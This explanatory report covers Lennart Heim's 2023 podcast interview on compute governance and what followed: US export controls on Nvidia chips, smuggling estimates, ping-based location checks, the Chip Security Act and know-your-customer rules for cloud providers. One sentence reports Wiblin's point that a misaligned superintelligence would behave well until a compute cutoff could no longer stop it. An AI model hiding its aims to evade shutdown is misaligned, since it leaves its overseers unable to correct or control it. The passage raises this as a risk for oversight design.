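# Lennart Heim's 2023 80,000 Hours interview on compute governance and its open questions

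## What did Heim argue in the 2023 interview, and which questions did he leave open?

Compute governance means influencing how others develop and use AI by controlling computing hardware, or at least knowing who holds it. Lennart Heim argued for it in a three-hour episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast on 22 June 2023. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that gives career advice. Wiblin and Harris (2023) published the recording and a transcript as *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*. Rob Wiblin, who hosted the episode and was the organisation's head of research at the time, doubted that any compute governance measures would be enough for long.

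Heim was a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and had come to policy from engineering. In 2021 he wrote a series of posts, *Transformative AI and Compute*, partly to test whether the subject suited him. There he described a background in electrical and computer engineering and research on running machine learning on devices with few resources. He later joined RAND, the American policy research institute. GovAI's undated profile, *Lennart Heim*, lists him as an associate information scientist at RAND, a professor at its graduate school and an adjunct fellow of GovAI, though he may have moved since.

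### The terms

Heim admitted that his field had no settled definition of compute. He mostly uses the word for the hardware needed to develop and run AI systems, but others also use it for the amount of calculation, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or division. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.

AI chips are processors specialised for AI work in data centres. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs, which began as graphics processors for video games. Google has its own, called TPUs. Developers use these chips for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers over huge quantities of data. Inference means running the finished model, such as when ChatGPT answers a question. Training a leading model takes a great deal of compute in a short time, but inference takes more in total. Heim's *Transformative AI and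 Compute Reading list* collects companies' estimates from 2021 and 2022 of how much of their AI workload was inference, which range from 60% at Google to 90% at Amazon's cloud business.

### From chips to models

Heim's argument starts with the inputs developers need to make an AI system: data, algorithms and compute. When Wiblin suggested talent as a fourth, Heim kept to the usual three, answering that skilled people matter because they improve those inputs. He reasons that a government can govern AI systems if it can govern their inputs, and the practical question is which input it can control.

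Algorithms are ideas written as computer code, and anyone with access to the file can copy it in a second. Data is nearly as easy to copy, though its volume slows a thief down, and much of it (Wikipedia, for instance) is on the open web anyway. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that someone has to manufacture and ship. A government can stop the shipment, and while one developer is using a chip's full capacity, nobody else can. Heim called this excludability in the interview, but in his reading list he treats the last point separately, as "rivalrousness".

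Compute is also easy to count, a property Heim calls quantifiability. Data is harder to assess, because 700 gigabytes of text could come from Wikipedia or Reddit, and researchers have no agreed measure of its quality. The value of a new algorithm is even harder to measure or predict. An outsider can calculate the most compute a company could have used to train a model by multiplying the number of chips, their speed and the time they ran. If a company ran 5,000 chips, each able to perform 300 trillion operations per second, for six months (about 16 million seconds), the maximum would be about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and any claim of a larger training run would be false.

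That figure is an upper limit. Heim had warned in the appendix to *Transformative AI and Compute* that rated speeds overstate real ones, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and that ten chips together do less than ten times the work of one. A rating also means little unless the number format is specified, since a chip processes short numbers faster than long ones. Most of this errs on the safe side for a regulator, because the estimate may exaggerate what a developer has trained but should not understate it if the regulator knows about all the chips.

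Heim calls excludability and quantifiability fundamental features of compute. Wiblin raised another advantage, the small number of companies that make advanced chips. Heim agreed but called this a "state of affairs" that could change. Nvidia designs its chips but has other companies make them, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, whose share of the most advanced chips Heim put at 90%. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A regulator therefore has to deal with about four countries (the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan) and a handful of companies. Heim thought this was unlikely to change soon because the chips are so hard to make.

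The distinction is fair, but excludability depends more on current circumstances than the interview suggests. A government can withhold a physical good only if it has power over the people who make it. If a hundred countries made AI chips, nobody could keep them from anyone for long, even though the chips would still be physical objects.

None of this yet concerns AI, as Heim pointed out. The link comes from scaling laws, the observation that models improve in a fairly regular way as developers train them with more compute and data. The compute behind leading models had been doubling about every six months, much faster than chips were improving. If more compute means more capable models, then whoever governs large amounts of compute governs the most capable models. Heim believed in mid-2023 that fewer than ten data centres in the world could train a system like GPT-4, then OpenAI's best.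 He acknowledged that a new algorithm that let anyone train GPT-4 on a smartphone would leave him with very little to govern. Wiblin worried that falling training costs would have a similar effect more slowly.

### "Leave my computer alone"

Wiblin objected that governing AI might require governing all chips, including those in phones, cars and some light bulbs, which would annoy many unrelated industries. Heim agreed that governing all compute was out of the question. He wanted to target AI chips in data centres, which draw around 500 watts each and need active cooling. He guessed that they make up less than 1% of all chips. When Wiblin asked whether he was counting chips or computing power, Heim conceded that their share of computing power was probably higher because they are so much faster. He gave no source for the 1% figure, which is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

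The reply is better supported on efficiency than on the 1%. Wiblin understood that each round of specialisation had made chips 10 to 100 times better at this kind of arithmetic, and Heim agreed that a developer using general-purpose processors might need a hundred times as many. A 2020 report by Khan at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Heim summarises in his reading list, puts the speed advantage at ten to a thousand times. So developers could get around a rule that covers only AI chips, but only inefficiently. Some hobbyists were already posting flags with a GPU on them and a dare to come and take it. Heim said he had no interest in their one GPU, or in a hundred, and began to care at around 5,000. Wiblin proposed the name "supercomputer regulation" instead, and Heim accepted it.

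### Three uses, none sufficient

Governments can use compute to learn who has chips, how many, where and, to some extent, what for. They can distribute it, giving more to people they want to help (Heim mentioned American and British schemes to supply academics) and less to careless developers. They can also enforce rules by refusing someone chips or cutting off a system that is already running. Heim compared this last resort to police getting a data centre to shut down an online drug market when they cannot reach its owner. In their introduction to the episode, Wiblin and Harris describe the underlying hope that a project training a frontier model would get its supercomputer only with a licence, much as airlines and makers of volatile chemicals already work under safety rules.

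Heim had changed his mind about how much compute governance can do. He said people used to present it as a complete answer to governing AI, but he had come to see it as a tool to use within other people's proposals. A regulator can use compute to pick out the models that deserve scrutiny, but has to look elsewhere for guidance on what to look for in them and what to do about it.

Heim also thought that taking chips away from a reckless developer would help somewhat with each of the three kinds of AI risk Wiblin listed: misalignment, where a system pursues goals at odds with those of its makers; misuse; and a general speeding-up of events that institutions cannot keep pace with, which Heim suggested calling "structural risks". He accepted Wiblin's point that cutting off its computing power would not stop a misaligned superintelligence, because the system would anticipate this and behave well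 until the cutoff could no longer stop it.

### The open questions

Heim's open questions turn up all over the conversation, often in the middle of an answer about something else. These are the main ones:

- How can a rule catch supercomputers and spare consumer devices? The danger lies in thousands of chips working together, but a buyer can acquire chips singly and connect them afterwards. A limit on speed alone would hit gaming hardware at once and, Heim guessed, a MacBook in five years. The American export controls of October 2022 tried to get round this by also looking at how fast chips exchange data. Heim wanted a chip that could work with a hundred others but not with ten thousand, and did not yet know how to specify one.
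- Can anyone enforce a limit on large training runs? "Um… Open question," Heim said. In favour, he thought that fewer than 100 organisations in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for months at a time. Against, cloud companies sell their service on the understanding that they cannot see what customers do with it. Netflix rents servers from Amazon, a direct competitor in video, on exactly that basis. The provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how many hours, because it has to send a bill.
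- How secure can a mechanism inside a chip be? Heim expected attackers to break everything eventually, at some cost, and a state that wanted AI badly enough would pay.
- Can a company prove that it did not train a model? Heim thought a developer could show that a certain amount of compute went into a certain model. But the same company also runs finished models, and perhaps a climate simulation, and an inspector needs an account of all those hours too. He knew of little research on this.
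- Who has the advantage, attacker or defender, once many people can train dangerous models? Heim hoped that the leading developers' better systems would protect everyone against the rest. He said frankly that he could not give exact answers.

Engineers and lawyers could in principle settle most of the questions on this list, but not the balance between attack and defence. That balance also determines how much the other questions matter, because a delay of some years gives defenders time to prepare if they are likely to win, but only postpones the harm if attackers are.

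Wiblin and Heim deliberately left civil liberties for another episode, though both thought them important and Heim warned that some of these mechanisms could enable a surveillance state. This leaves a gap, because whether a limit on training can be enforced depends partly on how much monitoring people will accept.

### Who was to answer them

Heim said so many questions were open because hardly anyone had been working on compute governance. He had seen an OpenAI post with a chart of training compute rising exponentially, searched for work on the subject and found little. At first he assumed it couldn't be important, because otherwise cleverer people would already have studied it. Wiblin recalled that a couple of years earlier only dozens of people, at best, were concerned with AI governance, so it was unlikely that any of them knew hardware. Heim said some people had looked into compute but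 never finished, because they got stuck or because governments hired them and they stopped talking to outsiders. The work also didn't fit easily into existing institutions. He was too technical for the international relations scholars and too political for the engineers, and no mainstream think tank treated compute as a field.

He therefore appealed to engineers who understand how AI chips work, ideally through a degree in electrical engineering with a focus on computing, and would have liked them in the US government immediately. He wanted semiconductor specialists to help design export controls, and cryptographers and security experts to work on proofs about training. People who had trained large models could tell him how many chips a cluster needs, how they connect and how much power they draw, details that AI companies usually keep confidential. He said much of his own work was translating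 between such people and policymakers. He thought it was easier to learn the technical side before governance than the reverse, though he and Wiblin also saw room for lawyers and economists. He recommended entering the field through GovAI's three-month summer and winter fellowships or the TechCongress Fellowship, which places technical people in the US Congress. For those further into a career, he recommended a sabbatical or a spell at a think tank.

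Many of the research questions existed only in Heim's head, and he asked listeners to hold him accountable if he had not published them within two months, by late August 2023. He seems to have missed that date. He last revised his reading list in November 2023, apart from small changes in 2024. Its entry for research questions contains only two older pieces by other people, one of them Anderljung and Carlier's *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (2021), and a note to himself to add the updated document. He may have published the questions later or elsewhere.

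Heim's 2021 list of questions shows how his interests had changed by the time of the interview. He introduced the list, in the appendix to *Transformative AI and Compute*, as questions he had scribbled down while reading, and starred the ones he thought more important. Under prices and hardware, he starred questions about measurement and forecasting, such as how much of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending and how much from better chips, which new kinds of hardware to watch, which metrics to trust, and whether AI could speed up the design of AI chips. Under "AI Safety" he came closer to his later concerns, asking whether one could switch hardware off remotely or build it to self-destruct. By 2023 he was asking how to write rules and check that people follow them. Policy had also changed since 2021, when he wrote in a footnote to the series that governments were "somewhat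 likely" to restrict exports of AI hardware more harshly within the next decades. The United States did so in 2022.

The literature grew quickly around the time of the interview. In 2021 Heim had found few papers and little data. Both reports on his list about hardware-enabled mechanisms, the functions in a chip that restrict or record its use, date from 2024, and his entries on the data-centre industry and on customer checks by cloud providers are mostly from 2023. His list begins with *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an overview by Sastry, Heim, Belfield and others. Its three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI, GovAI and Cambridge. The list still had gaps. Under the heading for voluntary action by chip companies he had written only "soon", and on verifying how much compute someone owns he listed only a 2011 article on arms control. But the complaint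 about think tanks no longer applied as strongly, since Just Security's author page *Lennart Heim*, also undated, describes him as leading the compute research in RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

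## Can governments control where AI chips go?

The United States was already trying to control where AI chips go when Heim and Wiblin spoke. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Wiblin could think of almost no other examples of compute governance.

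Heim distinguished controls meant to stop China making advanced chips from those meant to stop it buying them. He thought the US government needed both, since refusing to sell China chips achieves little if it can make its own.

The rules on chipmaking depend on allies. The United States has no equivalent of ASML or TSMC, but American companies supply software and lasers for ASML's machines, and the US government can threaten to withhold them. The Netherlands and Japan adopted roughly the same rules but, by Heim's account, maintained that these had little to do with the American ones. A stolen machine would not help China much, because ASML sends a team of engineers to live at the factory with each one, and hardly anyone else can run it.

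Heim was surer of this half than of cutting off the chips themselves, which he called "more debatable". On balance he favoured cutting them off, partly because it weakened the standard objection to regulating AI at home ("But China"), though he would have preferred a treaty.

### A rule with no speed limit

His doubts about the chip half were mostly about how BIS had written it. A chip needed a licence only if it was about as fast as Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS had added the interconnect bandwidth condition to exempt gaming hardware. Nvidia responded by selling versions of its best chips to China with the bandwidth cut to about 400 gigabytes per second and the computing speed unchanged.

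Heim estimated the penalty to the buyer at 10%, or 30% "if you're really lucky". A 100-day training run would then take 110 to 130 days, a delay that anyone who thinks AI is important will accept. He wanted a slowdown of ten times or more. At ten times, the same run would take nearly three years.

Heim also argued that controls become more effective over time. If chips double in performance and a buyer can get only the old ones, the buyer needs twice as many to keep up. After four doublings, it needs 16 times as many. Clusters are also growing. Suppose a developer with free access to new chips starts with 5,000 and doubles the number it uses at each step. After four steps it has 80,000 new chips, and the buyer limited to old ones needs 1.28 million to match it. Heim doubted that anyone could build such a cluster.

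The argument holds only if China is stuck with old chips. Under the 2022 rule, Nvidia could sell China each new generation at full speed as long as the interconnect stayed below 600 gigabytes per second, so the 16-fold gap would never open. When Wiblin suggested that Chinese models would fall steadily further behind, Heim answered that they would not under the rules then in force. The penalty from the limited interconnect might still have grown gradually, since faster chips have more results to exchange, but Heim expected chip speed to matter far more.

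The flaw let through chips that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later used to train its V3 model. According to its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, the cut-down version of Nvidia's H100. The run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly eight weeks.

### From the H800 to the H200

BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023. It dropped the interconnect test and set limits on "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, above the new main limit of 4,800. A further limit on performance per area of silicon covered smaller chips that a buyer might combine. As Heim had predicted, a cap on speed also affected gaming hardware. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 4090, exceeded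 the limit, and the company released a slower one for China.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. It has less than a sixth of the H100's processing performance but very fast memory, which suits it to inference, where chips spend much of their time fetching data. So the revision fixed the flaw Heim had found but left a smaller one. The Trump administration began to require licences for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

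| Nvidia chip | Total processing performance | Interconnect (GB/s) | Could Nvidia sell it to China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Not since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Until October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Not since 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,400 | 900 | Yes, but only under licence since April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Under licence since December 2025 |

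The larger reversal came in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip with more than three times the processing performance allowed under the 2023 limit. The chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. Trump had negotiated this arrangement with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In January 2026 BIS wrote the change into its licensing policy, which provided for case-by-case review of chips with a processing performance below 21,000.

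This undoes Heim's argument about time in a new way, because the penalty he describes compounds only if the export limit stays fixed. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, has a little more than twice the H200's processing performance. If Washington always lets China buy the generation before the newest, China stays about one doubling behind and never falls four behind.

For months, few H200s reached China. House records show that BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but list them as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to hurry approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Yet Kessler told Congress on 14 July that only a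 "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Sales must have picked up after that, because Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth in its latest quarter before it stopped shipping in November (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

### Third countries

Chips can also reach Chinese companies through other countries. In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and for eighteen months exporters were unsure which parts still applied.

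BIS rescinded most of it in a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the main changes. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. Shipments to qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but exporters must report them. Exporters also need a licence to send chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or their foreign subsidiaries. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

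BIS sets the threshold for "significant" at a total processing performance of 12 million, added up over all the chips in a data centre, or over several data centres if they work as one. That is about 2,400 A100s or 760 H100s. In 2023 Heim complained that the danger lies in the supercomputer while the law can only describe the chip. This rule describes the supercomputer, and its threshold is well below the 5,000 chips at which he became concerned. It can do so because it applies to what the buyer does with the chips, so someone has to find out how the buyer is using them.

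In early December 2026, BIS would still license H200s for China case by case, but Nvidia was not shipping any and had told investors to expect no data-centre revenue from the country. Blackwell chips remained off limits.

### Did the controls hold China back?

Huang has been the most prominent critic. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years, to the benefit of local rivals. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted by Technopolis News. Huang was defending billions in sales, but Chinese officials have indeed been pressing companies to buy domestic chips since 2025, and Huawei, the main Chinese maker, has customers it would probably not have won if Nvidia could sell freely.

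People who think the controls work cite Chinese developers' own statements. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Kessler testified in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Private analysts put the number higher, partly because Huawei had stockpiled TSMC-made parts. Even so, the licences BIS granted in the six months to May 2026 covered more than four times Kessler's figure. The smuggling is also evidence that China lacks domestic substitutes, since buyers would otherwise have little reason to take the risk.

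Both sides may be right, because the controls can leave Chinese developers short of compute now and give Chinese chipmakers a protected market later. Which effect is stronger depends on whether those chipmakers can get the machines to fill their orders, so Heim had reason to care more about the controls on chipmaking. The critics also tend to forget that Beijing was spending heavily on a domestic chip industry years before 2022. But the controls on chipmaking also have gaps. ASML cannot sell China its most advanced machines but still sells it older ones, and expects the country to supply about 20% of its revenue in 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

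Heim returned to the question at RAND. In a January 2025 commentary, *The Rise of DeepSeek*, he argued that the company's success did not show that the controls had failed. DeepSeek had used chips that were legal when it bought them, and controls take years to have an effect because companies keep using the clusters they already have. In a May 2025 commentary, *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, he expected that Chinese models would come close to the best American ones but that the United States would keep a large lead in total compute, which determines how many users a country's AI companies can serve and how many experiments they can run.

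This is a change of emphasis from 2023, when he and Wiblin discussed who could train the largest model. It is also harder to test, because outsiders can compare released models but have to estimate total compute, and part of China's share comes from smuggled chips.

### How many chips do smugglers move?

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. If the estimate is right, smuggling has not fully offset the export controls, but it could have given a Chinese developer enough chips to train a leading model.

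The estimate is uncertain because researchers have to assume how much smuggling went undetected. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whom Tavenner interviewed, gives this as the main reason for doubt. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum. The true number is twice that minimum if half of the smuggling went undetected, and ten times if 90% did. The chip trade is hard to monitor because most of the chips never enter the United States, and a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user.

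### A registry

Heim told Wiblin that he wanted some form of registry of anyone holding more than 5,000 chips. The government would then find out who was using the chips and perhaps for what. Heim chose that threshold because about 5,000 chips running for six months could train a model of the size that worried him. He imagined that AI developers would join voluntarily at first and that cloud providers might enforce the registry later, so the regulator wouldn't have to deal with every developer separately.

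A registry of this kind would cost little to run, because few organisations hold so many chips. But a count of chips goes out of date as chips improve. For example, 5,000 H100s do about three times the work of 5,000 A100s, so BIS's measure of total performance is better in this respect. A registry also records only what owners declare, and nobody with contraband chips will register them, so it needs some independent check on where chips are.

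### Measuring distance with a stopwatch

The leading candidate is ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means a round trip of at most 2,000 km, which puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, this rules out Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away. Cables bend and network equipment adds delays, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit. Timings from several servers narrow the area further. The chip also has to sign its reply with its own secret key, because otherwise another machine could answer in its place.

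A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one could mean either a distant chip or a congested network. Precision also depends on having servers nearby. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back. This accuracy is too coarse to distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia, but it is more than enough to distinguish either from one in China.

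For CSET in 2026, Feldgoise and his colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared five kinds of check: inspectors' visits, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes pings, satellite positioning and network mapping. They required each method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Tavenner reports that only inspectors' visits and pings met all four requirements. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

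They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of visits and pings. Visits did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. The ranking is fairly reliable because it holds across a very wide range of assumptions, but the simulations don't establish how many chips pings would find in practice. Feldgoise says that pings have "serious limitations" and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. He would use visits to follow up suspicious readings, and would at first let companies choose any method that meets all four criteria.

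### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make such checks compulsory. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require that exported AI chips carry a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether someone has diverted them, "to the maximum extent practicable". Pings would qualify, and so would periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who says they have no legal experience, objects that inspectors should come unannounced, as they do at nuclear sites, and that a year is too long. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill also accepts companies' own attestations. These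 are weaker than anything CSET approved, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on which checks the department chose.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, has since said that Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America reports this, citing an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

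Nvidia's actions soon made his account easier to believe. On 30 November 2026, it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States (newer companies that rent out AI chips) would have to run its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays, and already covers more than 100,000 chips (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia gave no starting date, but it is hard to call location tracking "infeasible" when the largest manufacturer plans to require it of customers. It is unclear whether the software is secure enough to meet CSET's criteria.

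Nvidia's other objection is that secret access or an off switch in a chip would help hackers and damage confidence in American technology, as its security chief, David Reber, argued in August 2025. Chinese regulators had summoned the company a week earlier over suspected tracking functions in the H20. The objection is strong against off switches and other mechanisms that control what a chip does, but much weaker against a timed reply, which reveals a chip's rough location without affecting its work. But foreign buyers may not care about the difference, and if they turn to other suppliers, the United States loses both the sale and the location information.

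The bill's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two other chip bills to the defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would tighten limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines. According to Faisal, who draws on Bloomberg's reporting, House and Senate leaders had already agreed to the additions, and Scott's approval was the last one needed. At a hearing the same day, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Congress had not yet released the final text of the defence bill, and in 2025 Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House support, to have a similar chip measure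 removed.

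## Can cloud providers and the chips themselves show what computing power is used for?

A government can know where a chip is without knowing what it is used for. If the chip is in a cloud data centre, the provider knows how much it is used, because it bills customers for chip-hours. But Heim pointed out that the same number of chip-hours could go to ten small training runs, one big one, or running a finished model for the public.

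The bill still puts an upper limit on how much computation a customer could have done. For 5,000 A100s over six months, the limit is about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak speed. At 40% utilisation, a typical figure for real training runs, the total is about 10²⁵ FLOP, which Wiblin and Harris describe in the transcript as roughly the training compute of GPT-4. A customer who rented 500 chips for the same six months cannot have trained a model with that much compute. A customer who rented 5,000 could have, so someone has to ask what the chips were used for.

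### Know your customer

Heim wanted know-your-customer rules, an idea from banking, to oblige cloud providers to establish who is renting large amounts of compute. He imagined two kinds of licence that a provider could check. The first would be for the developer, a sort of "AI driver's licence", because there is no model to examine before training. The second would be for the finished model, which would need to be tested for dangerous abilities and licensed before a provider agreed to run it. Wiblin asked what would stop a developer from going abroad. Heim proposed sending chips only to countries that enforced the same rules, so the scheme depends on export controls, which do not stop every chip.

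Heim also wanted police to have a direct line to providers so they could get a harmful system, such as an AI running a large disinformation campaign, switched off immediately. He even wanted a "big red off switch" in data centres, though he knew no operator would like one, because operators compete on keeping their machines running. Wiblin added that governments would need to settle the legal authority beforehand, or the harm would spread while officials made phone calls. Heim had not pushed the idea much and had seen little reaction to it.

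Cloud computing also helps with security, because people who rent chips never touch them. When a contract ends, the provider can reset the machine and check that its firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) is intact. Heim therefore liked the idea of "safe havens" of AI compute, well-protected data centres that serve customers remotely. The most extreme version was a "compute bank", modelled on proposals for a nuclear fuel bank, in which a new international agency would run data centres and decide who could use them. He said he was not recommending it.

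Wiblin pointed out that, under any such arrangement, whoever held the chips would have to watch closely enough to notice something dangerous without policing everything people do on computers. Both men worried about surveillance, and Wiblin also mentioned the concentration of power. Heim partly answered these concerns by saying he meant only AI compute. That excludes people's laptops, but their conversations with AI systems run in the data centres he wanted to monitor.

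### What a provider can see

Four months after the interview, Heim developed the banking idea with Janet Egan of the Harvard Kennedy School. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) starts from a gap in the export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying A100s but let them legally rent the chips. Egan and Heim preferred monitoring who rented how much to a blanket ban, which they thought would cost American providers business and push China towards its own chips. A provider can limit or end a rental at any moment, but a government cannot take back an exported chip.

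Their scheme would have applied from about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, so it would have covered only a handful of models in 2023. The provider would convert each customer's chip-hours into FLOP. Before a customer reached the threshold, the provider would ask in general terms what the compute was for and check the company's registration, its directors and anyone who controlled it or owned at least a quarter of it. It would report customers who fitted a "high-risk" profile, for example because the source of their money was unclear. None of this would require access to the customer's code or data.

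Banking is a mixed precedent. Egan and Heim recount that American banks largely neglected their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. By 2022, US financial institutions were spending an estimated $40.7 billion a year to comply with rules against financial crime. A compute scheme should cost far less because it would cover only a few customers of a few companies. But providers have little reason to question their biggest customers unless they risk a fine for failing to do so.

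Heim, Fist and colleagues looked more closely at what providers know in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), drawing on conversations and on the privacy policies of large and small companies. They were more optimistic than Heim had been in the interview. Providers already record power consumption and the traffic between machines to keep their systems working properly, and they should usually be able to tell from these records whether a very large job is training or inference.

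| Task | Could a provider do it in 2024? |
|---|---|
| Record chips and hours | Yes, for billing |
| Establish who a large customer is | Probably, with rigorous checks |
| Tell large-scale training from inference | Probably |
| Estimate the FLOP a large job used | Yes |
| Check which code or data a job used | Not without seeing them |
| Cut off a customer | Yes |
| Cut off one particular model | Not without seeing code or data |

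The table gives judgements of feasibility, not measured success rates. The last row shows a limit of Heim's direct line to the police. A provider can close an account but cannot search its data centres for a harmful model, so the police would have to know whose account to close.

The scheme also works less well for the largest developers, some of which own their data centres. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply when a company uses its own compute. But the company would then be reporting on itself, and the regulator would lose the independent source of information that made cloud providers attractive.

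### From proposal to rule

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training certain large AI models. The reporting requirement was based on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the department seems never to have issued a final rule. California's legislature went further in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify domestic customers too, and to be able to shut down their systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

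Congress has concentrated on China. A bill from July 2023 would have stopped American companies from supporting remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. The Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access much as it controls exports, passed the House in 2024 and again in January 2026. It seems to have stalled in the Senate and is not one of the three chip bills that Tim Scott backed for the defence bill. In June 2026 the congressmen Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act because, as Gottheimer put it, China was "simply renting what they can't buy". According to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the bill would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, whereas Egan and Heim had wanted to make reporting compulsory.

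BIS then issued its November 2026 rule on chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies, without waiting for Congress. Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026), reported that the rule followed closer scrutiny of chip exports after an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia. Exporters now have reason to find out who their customers serve, but the rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters. American law still does not seem to require a provider to ask questions when a domestic start-up rents 5,000 chips, the case Heim began with.

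### The chip that recognised one calculation

A government can use cloud providers to check on companies at home, but rival governments are unlikely to trust each other's providers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives this as a reason for building checks into the hardware. Another reason, which Heim gave, is that so few companies design and make AI chips that persuading Nvidia or TSMC to add them would cover most of the world's supply. Few other products would be affected. Heim had guessed that AI chips were under 1% of all chips, but he and a colleague later put high-end data-centre AI chips at less than 0.00025% of production, a figure cited in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

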